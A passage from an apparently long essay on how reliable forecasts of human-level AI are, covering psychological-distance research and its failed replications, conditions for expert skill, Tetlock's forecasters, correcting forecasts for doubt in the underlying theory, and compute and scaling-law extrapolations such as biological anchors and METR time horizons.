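The economist Robin Hanson has written about the theory on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he calls the two ways of thinking "near" and "far". His post *Near-Far Summary* condenses the theory to the idea that thinking about one near aspect of a thing tends to bring other near aspects to mind, and that the same holds for far aspects. If that is right, a person who thinks about a machine that may exist in 2060 will also tend to picture it in general terms, as something improbable that affects other people somewhere else.

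Several things must be true before this becomes a reason to discount forecasts of HLMI:

- Thinking about a distant date makes people think more abstractly.
- Abstract thinking leads them to give theories more weight.
- The extra weight makes them more confident.
- AI milestones count as distant for the people who forecast them.

Even if all of these hold, the effect could push forecasts of AI in either direction, because in the experiments distance in time raised people's confidence in whatever their general beliefs implied. When thinking about 2060, a researcher who believes that larger versions of current systems will eventually match people should become more confident that they will, while one who believes that such systems lack an essential ingredient should become more confident that they will still fall short. The effect would therefore widen disagreements between experts, and averaging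 their answers could hide the effect.

The argument also applies to extrapolating from trends. In a study described in Trope and Liberman's review, students at New York University looked at graphs of, for example, the average number of photocopies per student from 1999 to 2004. Each graph rose or fell steadily until the last year, which broke the pattern. The students then judged whether 2005 would follow the long-run trend or the recent exception. They favoured the trend more when the figures supposedly came from the university's campus in Florence than when they came from its campus in Manhattan. The study varied distance in space rather than time, but if the result carries over, a forecaster who extends a curve of benchmark scores to 2040 is as exposed to the effect as one who reasons from a theory of intelligence.

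### How much distance changes the way people think

Construal-level theory depends on the claim that distance makes thinking more abstract. Psychologists have tested this claim more thoroughly than the rest of the argument, and they usually report the results as a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

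In an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 people chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each of 19 everyday activities. Those who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow (d = 0.92). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would choose the abstract description more often than one from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

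Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated this experiment as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an experiment on one of the four kinds of distance, and 2,941 people took part in the one on time. Those who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined next year chose 9.41. The effect was d = 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. At that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the "next year" group would give the more abstract answers about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

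Among the other kinds of distance, space (d = 0.04) and likelihood (0.03) had effects indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect of −0.27, in the opposite direction to the one the theory implies. This was due to a fault in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions sound more flattering, so people chose them more often for someone similar to themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect vanished and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

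The questionnaire behind these results can detect abstract thinking. In a pretest, researchers directly asked some people to think abstractly and others to think concretely, and the two groups' scores differed by d = 1.42. Imagining next year instead of tomorrow had only about 6% of that effect.

Three other pieces of evidence also suggest that the original effects were too large:

- A preregistered experiment by Sánchez and others in 2021, for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, found an effect of distance in time of d = 0.276. That is in the expected direction, but less than a third of the 1998 figure.
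- *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes new versions of 20 randomly selected studies, each with two and a half times as many participants as the original and 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of less than about 0.2.
- A meta-analysis published in 2015 had combined the existing experiments and found a medium-sized effect. According to Calderon and colleagues, Maier and others (2024) reanalysed the same data with a correction for bias and got an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero. They also found many more positive results in the literature than experiments of that size should produce.

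Small samples help explain how the earlier literature could have been misleading. Experiments on distance and abstraction had a median of 70 participants, and Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment of typical size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. If the true effect is that small, a small study can reach statistical significance only by greatly overestimating it. When journals prefer significant results, readers see the overestimates.

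Defenders of the theory dispute this result in a 2026 reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They say that many participants in the large project were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language of the study, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also object that the instructions about distance were confusing or weak, or made one option more pleasant than the other, and that the project did not properly check whether the instructions had worked. The defenders reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of distance in time on abstraction.

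Some of these complaints are easier to answer than others. About a fifth of the participants in the experiment on time failed a question about what they had just read. Leaving them out did not change the estimate of 0.08, although the confidence interval then just included zero. Poor translations should have made the effect vary between languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that it did. The complaint about pleasantness is correct for social distance, but the predicted effect still did not appear after correcting for it. To check whether the instructions worked, Calderon and colleagues asked people how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt and found a large difference (d = 0.98). However, they asked participants in the other three experiments, not those who had imagined the activities, so the defenders can fairly call this an indirect check.

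The two sides disagree less about the effect of time than their argument suggests. Both find that people think somewhat more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow. The size of the difference is what matters for forecasting, and in the large preregistered studies it was roughly a tenth to a third of the original estimate.

### From abstract thinking to confidence

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not whether it makes them more confident in their predictions. They mention the 2006 experiments as an example of the theory's consequences for behaviour, a topic they deliberately left out. The audit drew its 20 studies from hundreds of experiments, so it is unlikely to have included the 2006 ones. The confidence result could therefore be correct even if the theory behind it is wrong.

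It would then need a different explanation. Suppose that thinking more abstractly, by one standard deviation, raises a person's confidence in a theory by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong effect. If distance in time changes abstraction by 0.08, its effect on confidence through abstraction is

0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04

A researcher would need about 20,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. With the larger estimate from Sánchez and others, the effect on confidence would be about 0.14, which would still require around 1,600 participants. An experiment of the usual size in this field would almost never detect the smaller effect and would usually miss the larger one. Calderon and colleagues raise the same puzzle about the whole theory, asking how such a weak effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on behaviour that other studies have reported.

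At least three answers are possible. The 2006 results may have been partly luck, as seems to be true of many others in this literature. Distance may affect confidence in some other way, for example because a person who has to run an experiment tomorrow feels nervous about it. Or the questionnaire may miss the relevant kind of abstraction. It measures whether people think about why or how they do something, which is not quite the same as whether they think about a theory or about the things that could interfere with it. Calderon and colleagues accept that the questionnaire covers only part of abstraction as the theory defines it.

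In a later experiment, Halamish, Nussinson and Ben-Ari (*In a Year, Memory Will Benefit From Learning, Tomorrow It Won't*, 2013) tested whether people rely more on theory when an event is distant. They showed 60 students a list of 24 word pairs and asked how many pairs they would remember in a memory experiment. Half imagined studying the list once and half imagined studying it four times. People generally believe that repetition helps, but when they predict their own memory they often forget to apply this belief and go by how easy the words feel instead.

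Students predicted a benefit from repeated study only when they imagined an experiment a year away. For that experiment, those who imagined four rounds of study predicted 11.8 correct answers, and those who imagined one round predicted 8.0. For an experiment tomorrow, the predictions were 8.7 for four rounds and 9.7 for one, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, with 84 students, the researchers left out the dates and instead got people to think abstractly or concretely by asking them why or how they do things such as saving money. Only those asked "why" predicted a benefit from repetition.

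These results fit the idea that people give theory more weight when they think abstractly. They are not strong evidence, because each of the four groups in the first experiment had only about 15 people and the key result only just reached significance (p = 0.032). The students predicted a score but did not state how sure they were of it, so the experiments can't show whether their confidence also rose.

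They do show that relying more on theory can improve a forecast. When Halamish and colleagues ran the memory test, recall of the difficult pairs rose from 50% after one round of study to 70% after four. Students who thought about the distant experiment were right to expect this benefit from repetition, which those who thought about tomorrow's ignored. As the researchers point out, whether distance helps or harms a judgement depends on how accurate the person's theory is. So even proof that distance makes people rely more on theory would not show that it makes long-range AI forecasts worse. That also depends on whether the theories behind the forecasts deserve that much weight.

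Evidence from other kinds of distance does not settle whether confidence rises with distance. The psychologists Armor and Sackett found that people's predictions were too optimistic for hypothetical tasks but accurate for tasks they expected to carry out. This fits the theory if a hypothetical task counts as remote, but people who will soon face the result also have an obvious reason to be careful. Distance may itself make people feel unsure. *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* concerns a link between distance in space and feelings of uncertainty. A similar link for time, if one exists, would work against any gain in confidence from abstract thinking.

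### Whether AI milestones count as distant

The experiments compared today or tomorrow with a date two months or a year away. By that standard, almost every AI milestone is distant, including a benchmark score expected next autumn. Forecasters are more interested in whether a milestone 40 years away produces more misplaced confidence than one five years away, but the experiments did not test dates that far ahead. The effect might keep growing with distance, or it might reach its full size within a year. Calderon and colleagues found that laboratories whose participants perceived a greater difference between near and distant dates did not get larger effects, which is weak evidence that the effect does not grow steadily with distance.

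Time is only one of the theory's four kinds of distance. To an AI researcher, a system that can do all of a colleague's work may be decades away but still feel close, because the researcher uses its predecessors every day. A member of the public might find the same system remote in every sense. If the theory is right, experts should rely less on general ideas than the public does when both consider the same date. Milestones that seemed hypothetical to researchers in the 2016 survey may feel much closer now, even where the expected date has hardly changed.

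Unlike AI forecasters, the participants in these experiments had the same information about the near event and the distant one, so any change in their confidence came from the date alone. AI forecasters can find out which models are in training and which benchmarks are nearly solved, which helps much more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2050. They may use general theories and trends for the later date simply because they have nothing better.

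In the spring 2026 question about AGI, the median expert's dates for a 25% and a 75% chance were 26 years apart. This wide range doesn't rule out overconfidence caused by distance in time, because the effect in the 2006 experiments concerned whether something would happen as the theory implied, not exactly when. The comparable survey answer would be the median expert's 80% probability that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey doesn't show whether that probability would have been lower if the same experts had been thinking about something closer.

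Comparing people's answers about near and distant milestones would not show whether distance in time makes them trust theory more, because the milestones also differ in kind. Questions about next year are usually about benchmark scores, while questions about 2050 are usually about machines that can do every kind of work. People may have good reasons to be more confident about one than the other.

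A direct test would need a prediction whose probability shouldn't depend on the date, as in Study 1. Researchers could describe a published result in which a larger language model outperformed a smaller one trained in the same way. They would then randomly split AI specialists into two groups and ask how likely the result is to hold up if a laboratory repeats the experiment. One group would be told that the repeat will happen next month, and the other that it will happen in five years. Since the models and the procedure would be identical, a higher average answer for the later date would be good evidence that distance in time had raised confidence.

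Such a test would need many specialists. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment with two groups needs 4,927 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found for time (0.08). If all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey had taken part, the experiment could have reliably detected effects of about 0.11 or more. That would be enough to confirm an effect as large as the one Sánchez and others found for abstraction, but not one as small as the effect for time.

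## When a theory justifies a forecaster's confidence

Astronomers are almost certain that a total solar eclipse will cross the United States on 12 August 2045, and neither the distant date nor their reliance on theory is a reason to doubt the forecast. So even if people trust theory more when an event is far off, this does harm only when the theory doesn't deserve the trust. Judging a forecast of an AI milestone requires knowing what kind of support its theory has and whether the forecaster has had a chance to become good at such judgements.

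### An eclipse, a trend and an argument

The eclipse forecast combines the laws of gravity and motion with measurements of the positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Astronomers understand the mechanism, can measure every input that matters, and have checked the same kind of calculation against a long record of past eclipses. This justifies giving a specific date and time a probability close to 100%. They can also estimate how wrong they might be. The Earth's rotation slows unevenly, for example, so they are less sure where the Moon's shadow will fall thousands of years from now.

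A calculation based on well-established laws can still be wrong if it leaves out an important input. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's temperature and the physics of heat conduction to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth, which nobody yet knew about. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times Kelvin's highest figure.

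A measured regularity gives weaker support. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call it a non-causal model, because people can extend the trend without knowing what drives it. They can justifiably expect it to continue for a while, with a margin of error based on its past variation, but they can't tell when it will stop or make claims about anything other than the measured quantity. Similar regularities in AI, called scaling laws, relate the computing power and data used to train a language model to how well it predicts text. Sarma and colleagues count these among the few inputs to AI forecasts that carry real predictive information. However, a scaling law doesn't show how good a model must be at predicting text before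 it can do a surgeon's job.

An informal argument about what intelligence requires gives the least support for a date. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines can never equal minds. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove, but Lucas claimed that people can see the statement is true. Armstrong and colleagues point out the hidden assumption that a program running on a real computer is more like a perfect logical system than a fallible person. Optimists have informal arguments too, such as that the brain is a physical object and so a big enough computer will eventually match it. A forecaster can use such an argument to work out what follows if its premises are true, and to identify possible difficulties. Until somebody tests the premises, the argument doesn't justify a probability near 0% or 100%, and it rarely implies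 a particular date.

No forecast of an AI milestone has the kind of support that the eclipse forecast has. A forecast of next year's score on a benchmark rests mostly on a trend. A forecast of HLMI usually joins a trend to an informal argument, and the trend can make the whole forecast look better supported than it is. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who believes that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power and uses Moore's law to find the year. The trend supports the claim about when computers will reach that power, but only the expert's judgement supports the claim that this much power is enough. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Such disagreement is to be expected if much of each forecast depends on judgement.

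### When experts become skilled

Expert judgement can be very good. Nurses in neonatal units have recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when such intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent years studying experts' successes and Kahneman their errors, but they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. In their view, neither picking individual stocks nor long-term political forecasting meets the first condition.

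An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together rather than on how good it is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident. A broad theory of intelligence may have this effect because it gives a forecaster one explanation for many separate facts.

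Experts can also be skilled at some tasks in their field and not others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) describes a study of temperature and rain forecasts in which the differences between tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters. An AI researcher who learns every week which experiments worked may become very good at guessing which will work next. That feedback teaches the researcher little about when machines will be able to do every job, but it may make them feel more confident about predicting it.

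Feedback can mislead forecasters when a forecast helps cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease. A confident AI forecast could similarly attract the investment that makes it come true, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of current forecasting methods.

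Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier argued that some researchers found experts impressive and others did not because they had studied different kinds of work. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. Shanteau listed ten features of a task that favour good judgement. A question about next year's score on an established benchmark has most of these features, but a question about HLMI has very few.

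| Experts do better when | Benchmark score next year | HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | No, new models appear every few months | No |
| They judge things, not behaviour | Partly, since results also depend on companies' choices | Partly, since investment and regulation matter too |
| They agree on what they are looking at | Mostly, if the test is fixed | No, they disagree about what would count |
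| The problem is fairly predictable | Often, over a year | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes | No, HLMI arrives at most once |
| Feedback is available | Yes, within months | Not before it arrives or the date passes |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, from past scores | Only for parts of the question |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Partly, but nobody can check that the list of parts is complete |
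| Decision aids are common | Yes, such as trend lines | Some models exist, but none has a record on HLMI |

Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. The only feature clearly in favour of these predictions was that people expect some errors. Even the benchmark column slightly overstates how favourable the conditions for forecasting are, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. Forecasters then have to start again on a new test with a shorter history.

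A forecaster can improve a forecast by splitting a large question into smaller ones, or by writing down a simple rule and following it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building a formula requires a set of similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and forecasters of HLMI have neither.

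### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of experts who forecast without these advantages is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), they averaged more than 12 years of experience and together gave 82,361 probability estimates. Other accounts give the number of forecasts as 28,000. The two figures are consistent if most questions had three possible answers, each with its own probability. For example, one question was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

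Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert did only slightly better than this baseline, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Years of experience and access to classified information made no difference, and experts did no better within their own specialties. Knowledge still helped somewhat, since the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

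The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two groups foxes and hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained events in many areas with a single theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, and were much more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and often qualified what they said. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same, while hedgehogs lost to both. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, adds that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, where even non-specialists who followed the news did better.

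The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), objected that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzee. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, where knowledge helps most, and had given the chimpanzee a ready-made list of sensible outcomes. Caplan's objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but it does not explain why foxes did better than hedgehogs, since both faced the same kinds of question. It also does little to help forecasters of HLMI, because that question is hard and disputed too.

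Another economist, John Cochrane, defended the hedgehogs in the same issue of Cato Unbound. He argued that theory is most useful for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to employment if a government raises taxes, whereas Tetlock had mostly asked for unconditional ones. He cited Milton Friedman, who used one simple line of reasoning in 1968 to predict that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the idea deserves a test but that testing it is hard, because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, and a forecaster who turns out wrong can say that the condition was never met. They also doubted the idea itself, because they knew of no evidence that experts are better at predicting policies than at predicting results, and because people tend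 to overestimate the likelihood of detailed chains of events.

Many AI forecasts can be excused in the same way if they fail. The HLMI forecasts in ESPAI, for example, are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. If 2047 passes without HLMI, researchers may disagree about whether a war or a shortage of chips was disruptive enough to excuse the forecast.

Gardner and Tetlock found a different defence more plausible. Hedgehogs make bold predictions, so they are often the ones who foresee events that surprise everybody else. Tetlock credits some of them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and neither had happened when Tetlock spoke in 2007. Whether the hits are worth the false alarms depends on how much harm comes from missing an event compared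 with raising a false alarm. People who foresaw rapid progress in AI may therefore deserve credit, but a reader needs to know what else they predicted before trusting their next forecast.

Tetlock did not assign people to think like hedgehogs, so his study does not show that theories make forecasts worse. Overconfident people may be drawn to grand theories. An astronomer who predicts eclipses from a theory of gravity also reasons from one big idea, and is nearly always right. The hedgehogs' theories had no such record of successful predictions, and hardly any theory of how AI will develop has one either.

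Kahneman and Klein drew the stronger conclusion from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. AI may be more predictable than politics, because some of what drives it, such as computing power, has grown fairly steadily. That is a reason to rely on measured trends, but it doesn't justify trusting a general theory of intelligence.

### Taking an AI prediction apart

Armstrong and colleagues offer a method for finding out how much a prediction rests on evidence and how much on the forecaster's word. They begin by classifying the prediction, which may give a date, describe what would follow from an event, set out a plan for building something, or make a general claim about the field, such as that AI is impossible. They also identify how the forecaster reached the prediction, for example by a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument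 or personal judgement.

Next they look for a version of the claim that could turn out to be false. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This doesn't rule out a machine that beats people in every situation a person will ever meet, so the argument, restated this way, hardly limits what future AI could do.

Trends have few stated assumptions to examine, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for hidden ones by imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They apply this test to a model by Robin Hanson, which uses the dates of past upheavals, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, to estimate when the next one will come. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the model would now give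 a different date. Moore's law passes more easily, because it is hard to think of small changes to recent history that would have stopped chips from improving. An obvious weakness of the test is that nobody can observe these alternative histories, and people may disagree about what would have happened in them.

Finally, Armstrong and colleagues check the available evidence and ask how far to trust the expert's judgement on the parts it doesn't cover. The answer depends largely on whether the goal needs only hard work and resources, which they call grind, or also needs new ideas, which they call insight. Engineers can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. In 2014 nobody had a sound method for predicting when it would be proved.

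Armstrong and colleagues first consider the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, and classify it as a plan that relied on expert judgement and on comparison with earlier successes. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed a major IBM computer. They had solved hard problems by building simple models and improving them, and they seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for intelligence.

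This was a reasonable guess in 1955, and Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable prediction available. But nobody had tested whether success with calculation would carry over to language. Rochester's machine also had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected computers of that size to think was implicitly assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thinking.

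The other case is *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field. Dreyfus had no background in computing and relied largely on philosophical argument. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he saw why computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context. He had also noticed a pattern of early success leading to grand claims and then disappointment. But he went too far in suggesting that computers were close to their limits and that truly intelligent machines would not be digital.

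Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that Dreyfus had been right where the better-qualified Dartmouth group was wrong. The comparison looks more even now that digital computers hold fluent conversations and prove difficult theorems. The Dartmouth group correctly expected machines to do such things, but expected them too soon. Dreyfus was right about the following decades but wrong about the limit of what digital computers could do. Each was right about either what machines could do or how soon, and would have been wrong to feel equally sure about the other. These two famous examples were chosen after the event, so they can't show how often experts or outsiders are right.

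### Correcting for doubt about the theory

Once a forecaster has identified the theory behind a prediction, they can include their doubts about it in the forecast. Let M mean that a milestone arrives by a certain date, and let T mean that the theory is sound and the forecaster has applied it correctly. The milestone can arrive with T true or with T false, and these two possibilities do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

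P(M) = P(M and T) + P(M and not T)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(M) = P(T) × P(M given T) + P(not T) × P(M given not T)

Suppose that a researcher's theory implies a 95% chance of HLMI by 2050. The researcher is 60% sure of the theory, and would put the chance at 30% if it were wrong. The forecast should then be

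0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69

or 69%. A researcher who answers 95% has reported what the theory implies and left out the doubt about the theory itself.

Ord and colleagues used this formula to examine reports on unlikely disasters. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals.

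A doubt this small would lower a 95% forecast only to about 94.9%, with the same 30% fallback. The correction matters more for AI milestones because the doubt is much larger. It also applies to sceptics. A researcher who is 60% sure of a theory that implies only a 5% chance of HLMI by 2050, and has the same 30% fallback, should answer 15%.

Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting the doubt into parts, since an argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. If a forecaster is 80% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model assuming the theory is right, and 94% confident in the calculation, the chance that all three are sound is about 60%. Because each figure is fairly high, a forecaster who doesn't multiply them may feel much more than 60% sure.

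The hardest number to choose is the fallback, the probability that the milestone will arrive if the theory is wrong. In the example above, a fallback of 10% would give a forecast of 61%, and a fallback of 80% would give 89%. Without any view on the fallback, the researcher can say only that the forecast lies between 57% and 97%.

This number can't come from the theory, because it applies only if the theory is wrong. In that case, the milestone could come either earlier or later than the theory predicts. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Similarly, a theory that ties AI progress to computing power might fail because somebody finds a much more efficient way to train models, and HLMI would then arrive earlier than predicted.

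Answering 50% to express ignorance doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster who knew nothing would have to give 50% to HLMI by 2030 and 50% to HLMI by 2100, which would imply no chance of it arriving in the seventy years between. A better approach is to list the ways the theory could be wrong. Suppose the theory is that larger versions of current systems will be enough. If they are not, researchers might or might not find another method. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely, and gives HLMI by 2050 a 50% chance in the first case and 10% in the second, gets a fallback of 30%. These numbers are still guesses, but other people can dispute each one.

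A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes the forecast depend less on the fallback. If two independent theories each imply 95% and each have a 40% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only 16% of the time, and the forecast rises from 69% to about 85%. But arguments about AI are seldom this independent. For example, two forecasts that use different data may both assume that good test results mean a system can do real jobs, and if that assumption is false, both fail.

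Applying the correction twice can also make a forecast too low, because someone who says 95% may already have allowed for the chance that their theory is mistaken. Surveys could avoid this by asking for the three numbers separately. The answers would also show how a forecast should change with new evidence. If an experiment refuted the theory in the example, the researcher who answered 69% should drop to 30%, while a colleague who reached 69% without the theory might have no reason to change their forecast.

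## Forecasts built on compute and performance trends

Some forecasters turn their theory of AI progress into a quantitative model. They take a measurable trend, such as growth in the computing power (compute) that developers use for training or in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They then extend the trend to a level they have chosen to represent the milestone, which gives them a date. The choice of level usually depends on judgement, and it can affect the date more than the trend does.

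### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra estimated it using comparisons with living things, which she called biological anchors.

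The lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person needs about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, the learning takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations

The highest anchor was evolution. Cotra added up the activity of every animal's nervous system since the first ones appeared and got about 10⁴¹ calculations. The other anchors, based on the human genome and on how much data a neural network as large as the brain might need, fell in between. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, then forecast how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and developers would raise their budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

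Cotra had data on prices, algorithms and budgets, but none on which anchor was right, and the highest, the evolution anchor, is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, the lifetime anchor. If the computation available for training grew tenfold every two years, moving the requirement from the lowest anchor to the highest would delay the milestone by 34 years. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she now had a lower requirement in mind, an AI good enough to automate AI research.

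In 2023 the research group Epoch AI released a similar model, the Direct Approach, which estimates the required computation from scaling laws instead of biology. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the model first with Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress, then with figures XPT participants gave in 2022.

| Source of the figures | Yearly growth in spending | Model's median date | Model's chance by 2070 | Same people's direct answer for 2070 |
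|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 2036 | 76% | Not asked |
| XPT experts | 6–20% | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| XPT superforecasters | 6–11% | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

The different figures, above all those for spending, moved the median by 29 years. The last two columns differ even more. When asked directly, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gave 53% when run with their own expectations about spending and algorithms. The survey defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy, as world output rising to more than 15% above its previous peak within a year. Superforecasters may have doubted that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast, not thought through what their expectations implied, or rejected something else in the model, such as its estimate of how much computation is enough. If they rejected that estimate, better data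 on spending would have done little to change their minds.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. This is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

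loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of fragments in its training data. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training would remove. Multiplying N by ten divides the second term by about 2.2, so each further tenfold increase reduces the loss by a smaller but predictable amount.

Such formulas can work well far beyond the data behind them. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model judges a decision by its odds rather than its result, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend.

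Abilities are harder to predict partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. To predict that ability from the loss, a forecaster would have to know which steps the task needs and how accuracy on each one changes with the loss.

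The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity is the loss on another scale, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The published figures give forecasters a better record of the trend, but they still need to decide how low perplexity must be before a model can do somebody's job.

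### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasters now prefer to extrapolate what AI systems can do. The non-profit METR introduced the most popular measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR assembled 228 software tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and timed software engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task. It then averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

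METR then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve to each system's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

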